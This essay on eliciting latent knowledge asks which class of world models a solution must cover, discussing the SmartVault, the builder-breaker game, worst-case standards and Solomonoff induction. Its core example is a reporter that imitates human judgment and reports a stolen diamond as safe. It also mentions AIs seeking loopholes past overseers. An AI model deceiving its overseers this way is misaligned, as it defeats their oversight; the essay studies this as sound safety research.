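# Which class of world models an ontology identification solution must handle

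## What ontology identification asks, and where a class of models enters

Ontology identification is the problem of finding, inside a machine's model of the world, the things people talk about. A system that learns to predict camera images or the weather builds an internal account of what produces its data, but that account may not contain anything that corresponds neatly to "diamond" or "cloud". To ask such a system whether a diamond is still in its vault, or to give it a goal that mentions diamonds, a person has to work out how the system's concepts relate to their own.

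An early version of the problem concerned an agent that revises its view of what the world is made of. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent whose utility function $U$ assigns a value to every state of an old model $O_0$, but which now uses a new model $O_1$. The paper proposes a map $\phi$ from new states to probability distributions over old ones, so that the agent can translate a new state back and apply $U$.

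Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, brought the problem to machine learning. They wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A machine learning model gets its concepts from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its error, rather than from a person's choice. Christiano and colleagues use "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK) for the general task of getting a trained model to report what it knows. They reserve "ontology identification" for the case where the model does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, so the definition already restricts which models a solution must handle. They were unsure whether this case made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK, and *Safety from Honesty in a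 Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) still describes ELK as not fully resolved.

### The SmartVault

The report's running example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond with a large array of sensors and actuators. The owner cannot operate the actuators by hand, so an AI system operates them. The system is built around a predictor, which takes camera observations and a candidate sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage scores well.

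This works even if nobody understands the actions. But some of the sequences that score well may swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and their footage looks just as good. Extra cameras help, but Christiano and colleagues choose not to rely on them because a capable enough search may defeat any given set, and needing ever more sensors to protect the diamond from one's own security system seems like a bad position to be in.

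The predictor, however, predicted the footage correctly. To forecast that the camera would still show a diamond after a theft, it presumably had to represent the theft somewhere in its computation. The variables and rules it uses to make forecasts are its world model. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) requires a world model's internal state to represent a changing world, and not only a changing computation. A world model's ontology is the set of variables or concepts in which it is expressed. A latent variable is a quantity in the model that is not observed but helps explain the observations, such as the diamond's position, which helps explain the camera's pixels.

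Whether a variable is latent depends on the observer. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that ELK should focus on variables that are latent for the person asking. They describe a drone whose operator receives the same laser-ranging data but cannot read it. The shape of an obstacle is latent for both of them, but the drone may still estimate it much more accurately.

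### Two reporters with the same training loss

The obvious remedy is a reporter, a function that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in human terms. In the SmartVault example, the reporter is a second output of the predictor's network, and people train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer.

Christiano and colleagues show how this can fail by supposing that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables pointing to it. The predictor takes the first part of the video and the actions as given, infers a distribution over all the other variables, and reads off the second part of the video. A human who sees the actions and the whole video infers values for a different set of variables.

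People want the reporter to be a direct translator, which computes each human variable as a function of the predictor's variables. Suppose the human has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor has a variable for every point in space recording what is there. The translator searches the points for the diamond and sets the human variable to match. A human simulator instead extracts only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a human would conclude from seeing them.

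Write $z$ for the predictor's internal state, $\tau$ for the translation into human variables, $b$ for the first part of the video, $a$ for the actions and $o(z)$ for the predicted remainder. Let $H$ be human inference, and let $g_q$ read the answer to question $q$ off the human variables. Then

$$R_{\text{direct}}(z,q)=g_q(\tau(z)), \qquad R_{\text{sim}}(z,q)=g_q(H(b,a,o(z))).$$

The training labels come from human inference. When the humans are right, the two formulas give the same answer, so the two reporters have the same loss. When the humans make a mistake, the simulator has the lower loss because it copies the mistake. Once the vault finds a plan whose footage would fool a person, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

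The report also gives a fully specified version set in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. Humans see only the number of live cells in each large block, and they think in terms of objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. When someone asks for the probability that a given object is at a given place and time, the direct translator adds up the predictor's probabilities for all cell histories with the matching pattern at that place and time. The simulator turns each history into block counts and reports what a human would infer from them.

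Christiano and colleagues note that the 2011 proposal is open to the same confusion. It gives higher scores to maps under which the two models behave alike. If someone has tampered with the sensors so that state $X$ looks like state $Y$, the best-scoring map sends $X$ to $Y$, which is the mistake the vault's owner needs to avoid.

Friedl and colleagues proved a formal version of this worry. Suppose the evaluator never errs in training but would err in some situation outside it, and the training strategy is indifferent between agents that perform optimally on the training distributions. Then the strategy may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally on the training distributions simulates the evaluator, for almost all environments that meet some technical conditions. The first result shows that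 the bad outcome is possible but doesn't give its probability. It also assumes that the agent's model and the true environment share one set of variables, so the problem can arise even when the ontologies don't differ.

To avoid the theorem's conclusion, a method has to prefer one well-performing agent to another, and the natural basis for that preference is how the predictor and reporter compute their answers. Whether the preference selects the right reporter depends on how the predictor works internally.

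### The requirement

Christiano and colleagues state their success condition for a given architecture, loss function and optimizer. With the class of models made explicit, it becomes a condition on a method $E$ that takes a predictor $M$ and returns a reporter $R_M$. For every $M$ in the class $\mathcal{C}$, every input $x$ and every narrow question $q$,

$$\text{if } M \text{ knows the answer to } q \text{ on } x, \text{ then } R_M(x,q) \text{ is correct},$$

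and the cost of training and running $M$ together with $R_M$ stays close to the cost of $M$ alone. The original wording is a little more forgiving: the model must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another.

The requirement is worst-case because it covers every predictor $M$, so a solution must work even on unlikely ones. It also covers every input $x$, including those where no human can check the answer.

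A narrow question already means something to the human and has an answer that would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what had happened. Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, while its overseers think of solid objects and ask whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. If the chair has stood there the whole time, the answer should be yes. If somebody has swapped it for a careful copy, it is clearly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. Borderline cases and anything the human has no concept for fall outside the requirement. If tiny machines in Bob's brain nudge him into naming 7 when he is asked for a random number, "chance" is an acceptable explanation. But if a machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls capitals, "he learned it at school" is not an acceptable explanation of why he answered "Paris".

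Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough for safety, since people who stay alive and well can leave the harder questions to their future selves. But they concede that narrow questions would not expose subtle manipulation, such as an advertisement chosen to shift someone's values years later.

"Knows" is the loosest word in the requirement. The report offers no definition, only signs which together strongly suggest that a model gave answer $A$ while knowing that $A'$ was better:

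- The question is unambiguously about something in the real world; call it $Z$.
- $A$ and $A'$ are very different answers.
- $Z$ has observable effects, which the human roughly understands.
- The model can predict how people talk about $Z$, including in hypothetical cases.
- $Z$ matters for the task: the best output would have been different had $Z$ been different.
- Some feature of the model's computation tracks $Z$ robustly, and the model achieves a lower loss because of it.
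- On this particular input, that feature earns the model a much better score than it would get if $A$ were the better answer.

A predictor that expects diamond-like pixels because a convincing fake will be on the pedestal shows all of these signs. None of the signs is necessary for knowledge, and Christiano and colleagues say they cannot test for them in an arbitrary case, so people must judge each case. Christiano and colleagues accept this because the proposals so far fail on cases nobody would dispute. Relying on judgment becomes harder to accept as the class of models widens, because someone then has to recognise "a feature that tracks $Z$" in any kind of machinery.

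Friedl and colleagues give an exact definition of honesty, under which an answer $y$ about a variable $Y$ is honest if no other value is more probable given the agent's own model and observations. An honest agent can still be wrong, and the requirement above does not penalise a reporter for that kind of error. For example, a football referee who trusts a linesman who gets one call in a hundred wrong will be honest but wrong on that call. The definition is exact because it relies on a shared set of variables. Friedl and colleagues also ask what an honest answer would be about a variable that maps to nothing in the agent's model.

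Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds only a small amount of computation, ideally an amount that grows more slowly than the computation the model itself needs. This rules out an approach that might work with enough computation, in which AI assistants do ordinary science until humans understand everything the predictor understands and can label the hard cases themselves. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor, with a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could well take much more computation to train. They worry that if the safe version needs much more computation, developers will have strong incentives to build the unsafe one.

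### What a larger class does

Let $S(\mathcal{C})$ be the set of methods that meet the requirement for the class $\mathcal{C}$. A method belongs to it only if it works for each member, so

$$S(\mathcal{C})=\bigcap_{M\in\mathcal{C}}S(\{M\}), \qquad \text{and } \mathcal{C}\subseteq\mathcal{C}' \text{ implies } S(\mathcal{C}')\subseteq S(\mathcal{C}).$$

If the questions, the resource limit and the meaning of "knows" stay fixed, adding models to a class can rule out methods that worked before, but it can't make a failing method work. An impossibility proof for a class therefore also holds for every larger class, though not necessarily for smaller ones. A method that works for a class also works for every smaller class, but it may fail on a larger one.

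If a class contains only one model, and a correct reporter for it exists that takes little compute, the task is trivial in theory because the method can ignore its input and return that reporter. This can fail with as few as two models. Christiano and colleagues imagine a translator that detects the diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. Renumbering the variables leaves the predictions unchanged but makes the translator's answers meaningless. The human simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it keeps working after many more such changes.

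A real difference between predictors would involve more than how their variables are numbered. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, one predictor expects a steady image of a diamond because it treats the diamond as a basic object whose properties persist, while another derives the same image from light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. *Math for AI safety* (2026) raises the general question of whether models that predict identically must have internal variables that translate into one another's. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee a translation, so suitably restricting the models helps.

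The problem becomes easy if the translation from the AI's features to the human's is restricted enough. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses a linear translation $\Psi$ satisfying $\Psi\circ\hat\lambda=\lambda$, where $\hat\lambda$ gives the strengths of the AI's features in a situation and $\lambda$ gives the strengths of the human's. A linear map is determined by its values on any set of vectors that spans the space. So if the situations people understand give feature vectors that span the AI's feature space, the translation's values in those situations determine its values in the situations people don't understand. This doesn't follow if the translation can be any function.

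A narrower definition of "knows" can exclude some of the same counterexamples as a narrower class. A predictor that does not know the answer to a question meets the requirement on that question by default, so one can dismiss a counterexample either by dropping the model from $\mathcal{C}$ or by denying that it knew the answer. An argument about the right class can therefore turn into an argument about knowledge without anyone noticing.

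The candidate classes range roughly from wide to narrow, but they are not strictly nested. For example, exact inference in a huge Bayes net may be far too slow to count as an efficient program.

- All computable predictors. This is also the setting of the diamond maximizer, a thought experiment about an agent whose only goal is to make diamond.
- Very large probabilistic models, with many more variables than any human model.
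- All efficient programs, including programs whose code hides how they work.
- Models that gradient descent can reach.
- Models trained on human data, which is full of human concepts to begin with.
- Models with restricted structure, whose predictions fix their latent variables up to harmless changes such as relabelling.
- Function classes, or priors (weightings over hypotheses, fixed before the data are seen), that come with learning guarantees.

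Christiano and colleagues say they want a method that works however gradient descent shapes the model, which appears to be the fourth class. But they use enormous Bayes nets as counterexamples and do not show that gradient descent would ever produce one.

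## How the worst-case method decides which models count

Christiano and colleagues can use these enormous Bayes nets as counterexamples because they test each idea with a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes how it could fail. They do not define the class $\mathcal{C}$ in advance. In effect, it contains whatever models the breaker is allowed to use.

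### The builder and the breaker

For the obvious strategy, which trains a reporter on easy questions, a round of the game goes like this:

1. The builder proposes the strategy: train on questions that people can answer confidently.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail. Here the predictor and the human use different Bayes nets.
3. The builder describes the reporter they hope to get in that world, which is the direct translator.
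4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead, which is the human simulator.
5. The builder may argue that the scenario is implausible. They can ask the breaker for more details and look for an inconsistency, or argue that the strategy would find the good reporter after all.

The breaker needs another test case if the builder wins the argument, and the builder needs another strategy if the breaker wins, though the builder can often revise the hoped-for reporter first. Since only narrow questions count, the breaker needs a case of clear failure, such as one in which a thief swaps the diamond for a fake and takes the real one. Replacing the diamond's atoms one by one over many years would be too borderline.

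The breaker can often win again without changing the predictor. Suppose the builder asks one person to operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label the footage. The operator might exploit one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software, while an observer thinks to check only three others. A reporter that imitates the observer then gets the label wrong. As the breaker, Christiano and colleagues respond with a reporter that reasons better than the observer but still uses human concepts, so it checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter matches the operator's labels but still misses tampering that human concepts don't cover.

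Paul Christiano described the same procedure, for AI alignment in general, in *My research methodology* (2021). A commenter there noted that programming-language researchers use a similar loop to synthesise programs. The goal is to settle a statement with two quantifiers,

$$\exists E\;\;\forall M\in\mathcal{C}:\quad E \text{ works on } M .$$

The loop keeps a finite list $Y_n=\{M_1,\dots,M_n\}$ of the counterexamples found so far. One step looks for a method $E_n$ that works on every model in $Y_n$, and the next looks for a single $M_{n+1}$ in $\mathcal{C}$ on which $E_n$ fails. Each step is a search with one quantifier, which is much easier. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required a winning proposal to handle every counterexample already described, so that the breaker would need a new one.

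For some programs, a computer can verify that no counterexample remains, but in the ELK game the builder learns only that nobody has thought of one. When a commenter raised this, Christiano replied that the distinction won't matter until someone has a strategy with no known failure, and that people should then try to explain why no failure story is possible.

### What makes a model plausible

Christiano and colleagues defend the Bayes net test case on the ground that it "isn't logically inconsistent or physically impossible". How likely such a predictor is makes no difference, so the game's rule for membership is roughly

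$$\mathcal{C}_{\text{game}}=\{M:\ \text{nobody can show that } M \text{ contradicts logic, physics or an agreed assumption}\}.$$

The burden of proof is on the builder, and the class of models can shrink as people learn more. When the researcher Rohin Shah asked how to tell whether a failure story is good enough, Christiano said he treats a story as plausible until someone proves it implausible, which he called "a pretty low bar".

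In practice, he tests a story by making it more concrete. He asks what kind of model the training produced, why it performed well in training, and why it would later do something terrible. If the details contradict each other, he goes back and tries different ones. He can't specify a billion parameters one at a time, so after adding a limited number of details, he accepts the story as plausible enough.

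One of Christiano's own stories, about imitative generalization, failed this test. Imitative generalization is a proposal to search for a model of the data that people can understand and use to make predictions themselves. In the story, the best model simulates the world atom by atom and reads the data off the simulated computer that stores it. Facts about how the atoms relate to people or diamonds make the model more complicated without improving its predictions, so the search leaves them out. Christiano then noticed that no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. He repaired the story by letting the AI reason at a level coarser than atoms but still lower than the human one, or just alien to it, and the original problem came back.

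The rule still leaves a lot to judgment, though the example makes it look fairly disciplined. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Shah offered a story: the designers overlook some circumstance, the model learns a rule of thumb that fails there, and then the circumstance arises. This story could be told about almost any method, so if it counted, the breaker would almost always win. Christiano replied that he would want to know what the rule of thumb was and why it led to disaster. Shah accepted that, but said the method took a fair amount of intuition, which he didn't think he could reproduce yet. Two careful breakers might therefore admit different models.

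Christiano compares this with the early days of modern cryptography, when people told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security. He concedes that a computer scientist describing a hard case for a graph algorithm can, if necessary, write down the whole graph, whereas nobody can write down everything in a story about the world.

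The game also excludes some failure stories. Christiano rules out those that depend on the model being too weak, such as a model that can't use language or roughly understand what people want. Christiano and colleagues set aside a reporter that answers correctly except when the year is 2022, when it says "banana", because they expect realistic regularization (a penalty or constraint that favours simpler solutions) to deal with it. They also mostly ignore mistakes in the human labels, partly because learning the direct translator robustly seems hard even without them. Only the exclusion of weak models narrows the class of predictors, while the others restrict which reporters and training labels the breaker may use.

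### What "no matter how SGD shapes its mind" covers

Christiano and colleagues describe the class with the phrase "no matter how SGD shapes its mind internally". SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a random sample of the training data.

This sounds like a much smaller class than $\mathcal{C}_{\text{game}}$, but the wording leaves most of its boundaries unspecified. The formal problem statement names no particular architecture, loss function or optimizer. The loss might measure how well the model predicts video or human labels for images. Christiano and colleagues also want strategies that work however far developers scale up their models, so there is no upper limit on model size.

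The order of the quantifiers matters here. Let $T$ stand for a complete training setup, including the data, and let $\text{Reach}(T)$ be the set of models it could produce. The problem statement asks for

$$\forall T\;\;\exists E_T\;\;\forall M\in\text{Reach}(T):\quad E_T \text{ works on } M,$$

which lets the builder design a different method for each setup. A single method for every setup would be a stronger result, with $\exists E$ in front of $\forall T$. A research team that expects to see only transformers, the architecture behind most language models, could get by with much less than either.

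It's also unclear what "could produce" means. Training usually starts from random weights, often drawn from a normal distribution, which gives every region of weight space some probability. A run could therefore start next to almost any stable, low-loss solution and settle there. The chance may be tiny, but the game ignores probability. Read literally, the phrase excludes few of the low-loss networks that an architecture can express. To exclude more, someone has to set a probability below which a model doesn't count.

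Christiano accepts that his stories involve unrealistic models, such as a network that only simulates physics or derives conclusions from a list of axioms. He expects real systems to be messier but to contain steps that resemble these. If a technique fails on simple thinking, he doubts that it will work on complex thinking, and he knows of no alignment proposal that relies on complexity itself. Christiano and colleagues add that messiness may only delay a method's failure. As a caricature, they imagine a method that works for Bayes nets with up to $10^9$ parameters and for real systems with up to $10^{12}$, because most of a real system's parameters don't belong to one unified model.

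This defence of simple test cases is reasonable but incomplete. Christiano himself says that a bigger, messier model is more likely to have some piece with a desirable property, such as a neuron whose behaviour people can understand, and less likely to have that property in every piece. One understandable piece might be enough to answer a question about the diamond, but a method that has to answer every narrow question needs such a piece for each one, and a messy model isn't guaranteed to have them all.

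### Narrowing the class by assumption

When all his strategies fail and he has no new ideas, Christiano allows himself another move. He can add an assumption about the world that he thinks makes alignment possible, and throw out every failure story that violates it. If the assumption is $A$, the class becomes

$$\mathcal{C}_A=\{M\in\mathcal{C}: M \text{ is consistent with } A\},$$

and some methods that failed on $\mathcal{C}$ may work on $\mathcal{C}_A$.

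His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that people with aligned AI could do whatever an unaligned AI of similar strength could do to gain influence. That assumption is about competition in the world. The useful assumptions for ontology identification are more likely to concern the predictor, for example that it learned from human writing or that its predictions determine its latent variables.

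One commenter on *My research methodology* complained that AI safety researchers are far too reluctant to make this move, and blamed the machine learning habit of trying to approximate a function while assuming nothing about it. For an AI agent, the function that matters most describes the environment, so a researcher with this habit can't even assume that the environment contains a powerful overseer.

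The commenter designed an agent with three safety interlocks that help people keep control. The agent could still cause a disaster if its predictive model wrongly predicts that removing the interlocks would leave the agent's hardware untouched and bring excellent results. The commenter assumes that the risk of this error is very low, and proposes simulations and real-life experiments to make the assumption more credible.

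An assumption like this does not fit easily into the game, because it means accepting a small risk of the bad case, and the breaker's rule ignores how small the risk is. But the assumption is explicit, so people can argue about it and test it, whereas many optimists seem to rely on assumptions they haven't stated. Christiano and colleagues say that people who expect alignment to work out in practice tend to hold one of two beliefs. Some think ELK will be easy even for extremely capable systems, perhaps because mismatched ontologies never cause trouble. Others think humanity can stop at weaker systems, supervise them by breaking tasks into pieces people understand, and use them to find something better. The first belief narrows the class by how models think, and the second by how capable they are.

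### Whether an unlikely model should count

The main reason to consider a wide class of models is that a strategy may fail suddenly. One that relies on people catching an AI's tricks could stop working soon after the AI outsmarts them. Christiano and colleagues worry that there would be little warning and too little time afterwards to invent a replacement. Experiments on today's models can't rule this out, because the failure would appear only in more capable ones.

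A wide class also speeds up the research. Telling one story about how an algorithm fails is often easier than working out how it behaves in practice, and a theorist can reject many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one. Experimenters learn what to measure even from a failed search. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the approach may completely miss strategies that exploit structure in realistic models.

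Buck Shlegeris, in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), argues that people conflate several reasons for assuming the worst. If a misaligned AI is looking for a way past its overseers, a rare loophole is as dangerous as a common one. SGD doesn't select for harmful models, so if half of the models it might find were aligned, there would be a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. Shlegeris writes that, when it comes to what training produces, how common the bad models are matters much more than whether any exist.

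The ELK requirement applies to every input $x$ and every predictor $M$. A worst-case standard over inputs is justified because the SmartVault's search for high-scoring footage will tend to find the inputs on which a reporter can give wrong answers. Nothing comparable searches for the predictor that is hardest to translate, so a worst-case standard over predictors needs a different justification.

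Shlegeris draws an analogy to cryptography. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although this is usually false. A scheme that is secure under this assumption is also secure when the eavesdropper reads fewer messages. If no scheme is secure under it, cryptographers learn that they must keep the eavesdropper out some other way. Similarly, researchers can assume a nasty predictor without believing that the real one will be nasty, as long as the problem remains solvable.

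In the comments on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, one researcher argued that most worst-case assumptions make the problem impossible, but that many assumptions grounded in experiments may hold all the way to human-level AI. The no-free-lunch theorem is a well-known example of such impossibility in machine learning. It implies that, averaged over all possible functions, no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other. Another commenter replied that some worst-case goals still make sense. Even when a learner can't guarantee good predictions, it can guarantee low regret, which means doing almost as well as the best option in some fixed set. ELK's goal is also relative, because the reporter only has to match what the predictor knows. This removes one source of impossibility, but it doesn't show that a reporter can always find that knowledge.

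There are standards between "every model" and "the average model". The commenters mention performance at a chosen quantile, which engineers use when they ask how slow the slowest 1% of requests are. Applied here, with $D$ as the distribution of models that a training setup produces, it would require

$$\Pr_{M\sim D}\big[E \text{ works on } M\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

This fits Shlegeris's point about SGD well, but the choice of $\delta$ matters. With $\delta=0.001$, a single training run is fairly safe. If developers train a thousand models independently and the method fails at exactly that rate, the chance of at least one failure is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. A bigger difficulty is that nobody can sample from $D$ for systems that don't exist yet. The case for a wide class is strongest if $D$ will change unpredictably as models grow, and much weaker if experiments on current models are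 a good guide to $D$ for future ones.

### Too wide or too narrow

If the class is too wide, no method works for all of it, and $S(\mathcal{C})$ is empty. Researchers may then spend years on models that will never exist and reject methods that would have worked on every real one. They may not be able to tell that the task is impossible rather than just hard. If somebody proves it impossible, they can recover, because the proof may reveal which assumption is missing. For this reason, Christiano counts a convincing account of why alignment could be impossible as a kind of victory.

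If the class is too narrow, a method can come with a perfectly good proof that has nothing to do with the model somebody trains. For a method that works on all of $\mathcal{C}$, the proof guarantees only that

$$\Pr_{M\sim D}\big[E \text{ works on } M\big]\ \ge\ \Pr_{M\sim D}\big[M\in\mathcal{C}\big].$$

The method might still work on models outside the class, but people would need some other way to find out. They may not realize they need one, since checking whether a trained network belongs to $\mathcal{C}$ can itself require understanding how the network works internally.

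Cryptography has this problem as well. When the researcher Wei Dai asked why the history of security proofs didn't make him more pessimistic, Christiano replied that he expected a layperson with a background in theory could quickly describe attacks that the proof doesn't rule out for almost any practical system with a claimed proof of security. He guessed that this was probably true even of SSH, a widely used protocol for logging in to remote computers. He took this as a sign that people usually care too little about security to close the gaps. It also means that a proof covering only a convenient class of attacks can leave out attacks that experts already know about.

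Shlegeris gives a rule of thumb for choosing how hard a problem to work on. If the chance of success $p$ follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve in the amount of progress made, a little extra progress raises $p$ in proportion to $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and about 0.01 when $p$ is 1% or 99%, so the same progress raises the chance of success about 25 times as much at 50% as at either extreme. The rule favours a class of models that researchers have a real chance of handling over one that is nearly hopeless or nearly trivial. A commenter added that where everyone else is working also matters.

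### The odds in 2021

Christiano was hopeful about solving the worst case, but he warned that it might be impossible and called feasibility one of his biggest concerns. In *My research methodology* he gave a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story. In the ELK report that December, he put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%, though his co-authors held different views. He based his optimism about alignment in general on "a soup of optimistic intuitions", including that problems in theoretical computer science surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear account of why there isn't one.

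No worst-case solution has followed. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the Center evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of them $70,000 in total. The Center then turned to explanations of model behaviour. Its *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes a plan to define what an explanation is, find sufficiently specific explanations for important behaviours, and check whether a new instance of a behaviour has the same explanation. The Center had no simple argument that such explanations could be found efficiently, and considered this the main technical risk.

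A former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) became sceptical of its whole agenda and explained why in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. A later reply says that the plan has since become much more concrete. According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the plan now starts with estimators that are accurate on average over random networks, and adds information gathered by watching a network train.

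## Requiring a solution for every computable predictor

Researchers first posed the problem for an agent that has unlimited computing power and treats every computer program as a possible account of its observations. Only later did they ask how gradient descent shapes a model. If the agent has a goal about the outside world, a solution must identify what that goal refers to inside whichever program predicts best. That could be any program, so this is the widest of the candidate classes.

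### The diamond maximizer

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks for a program that, given a large enough computer, would turn about as much of the universe into diamond as physics allows. He chose diamond because it is easy to define as carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. The agent's utility is the total time that atoms spend bonded this way. The agent doesn't need to learn human values or be efficient, yet the task is still unsolved, so complicated values can't be the only source of difficulty.

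A simpler version puts the agent on a computer outside its environment, with no similar agents to reason about. Yudkowsky thinks ontology identification is then plausibly the main remaining difficulty. In a comment, Christiano doubted that the diamond problem was much easier than the real one.

### Learning from all programs at once

The agent has to learn without knowing in advance what kind of world it is in. Ray Solomonoff's answer, from the 1960s, was to start with every computable hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets this out for a predictor that watches a sequence of bits and gives a probability for the next one. A hypothesis is a probability measure $\mu$ over sequences, and it is computable if a program can calculate $\mu(x)$ for every finite sequence $x$. There are only countably many of these, so one can list them, give each a positive weight $w_i$ with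 a total of at most 1, and mix them:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x), \qquad \xi(b\mid x)=\frac{\xi(xb)}{\xi(x)}.$$

Since $\xi(x)\ge w_i\,\mu_i(x)$, the mixture's total loss is never much worse than that of any hypothesis in the list:

$$-\log_2 \xi(x)\;\le\;-\log_2\mu_i(x)+\log_2\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

A hypothesis with weight 1/1024 can beat the mixture by at most 10 bits, however long the sequence gets. If some computable measure generates the data, the mixture's predictions converge to the right probabilities with probability 1.

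The best-known version favours short programs. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives it as

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $U$ is a universal computer, $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and the sum covers every program whose output begins with $x$. One 10-bit program counts for as much as 1,024 programs of 20 bits.

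No computer can make these predictions exactly. An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam takes any computable predictor and builds a computable sequence that the predictor never learns, by choosing at each step a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50%. The mixture learns every computable sequence, so it can't be computable. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that the choice of universal computer changes the prior and the predictions, and that different computable approximations do not always converge.

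The guarantees also cover only predictions. The bound above does not depend on how a program computes $\mu_i$, so two programs can receive the same weight even if one tracks objects and the other does something unrecognisable.

This is the difficulty in *Ontology identification problem*, an explanatory article on the AI alignment website Arbital. It considers AIXI, an agent that combines Solomonoff's method with a choice of actions, and AIXI-tl, a finite variant whose hypotheses are programs shorter than $l$ bits that run for less than time $t$. People know what the programs' outputs mean, because the agent compares them with the bits from its webcam, but they don't know what anything inside the programs means. If they settle for a goal about the webcam's input, such as images of diamonds, the agent can put pictures of diamonds in front of the camera.

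In an extreme case, the best program might simulate a large universe, find a superintelligent civilisation in it, and motivate that civilisation to predict the webcam's next bits. To count the diamonds, a reporter would have to decode the simulated universe, find the superintelligence and read its thoughts. Even then, this would work only if the superintelligence had a concept of diamond and had worked out how much there was in the agent's own world.

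One could instead allow only hypotheses that people can read. Arbital describes a hypothetical agent, AIXI-atomic, that considers only universes made of classical atoms, so that one fixed rule can count the diamond in each. But the real universe isn't made of classical atoms, and the simplest atomic hypothesis that fits the results of quantum experiments is a giant computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. AIXI-atomic would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside that computer. Its hypotheses can reproduce every observation, but the carbon in them is never the kind that people meant.

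### Carrying a goal from an old model to a new one

A sensible agent that discovered nuclear physics would decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, by Peter de Blanc, describes a method for this kind of translation between small models.

Each model has a finite number of hidden states. At every time step it receives an action $x$, moves to a new state with probabilities in a matrix $T^x$, and emits a sensor reading with probabilities in a matrix $A$. Alongside the map $\phi$ from new states to old ones, de Blanc looks for a map $\psi$ in the other direction. He wants each model to be able to stand in for the other: translate a state, let the other model take the action, translate back, and the result should match. The search therefore minimises

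$$\sum_x\Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)\Big]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi),$$

where $D$ adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between matching columns.

In his worked example, a robot thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five positions. The best of ten hill-climbing runs found the translation below. The last column shows the same translation applied to a different goal, standing in the second position of the old four-position model.

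| New position | Old position | Utility: right end | Utility: second position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over as hoped, but the models don't match perfectly. A step right from new position 2 leads to new position 3, but the route through the old model gives new position 3 a probability of only 0.283 and new position 4 a probability of 0.715.

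The method assumes that both models have finitely many states, that someone has their complete matrices, and that the models share the same actions, sensor readings and time steps. People must also have understood the old model well enough to assign utilities to its states. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't tractable for large ontologies. A program with just 300 bits of memory can be in $2^{300}$ states (about $2\times10^{90}$), and $\phi$ needs a column for each.

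### What Rice's theorem rules out

A method that works for every computable predictor has to determine properties of arbitrary programs, and Rice's theorem limits which properties an algorithm can determine. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, so two programs with the same outputs on every input either both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide a non-trivial semantic property for every program.

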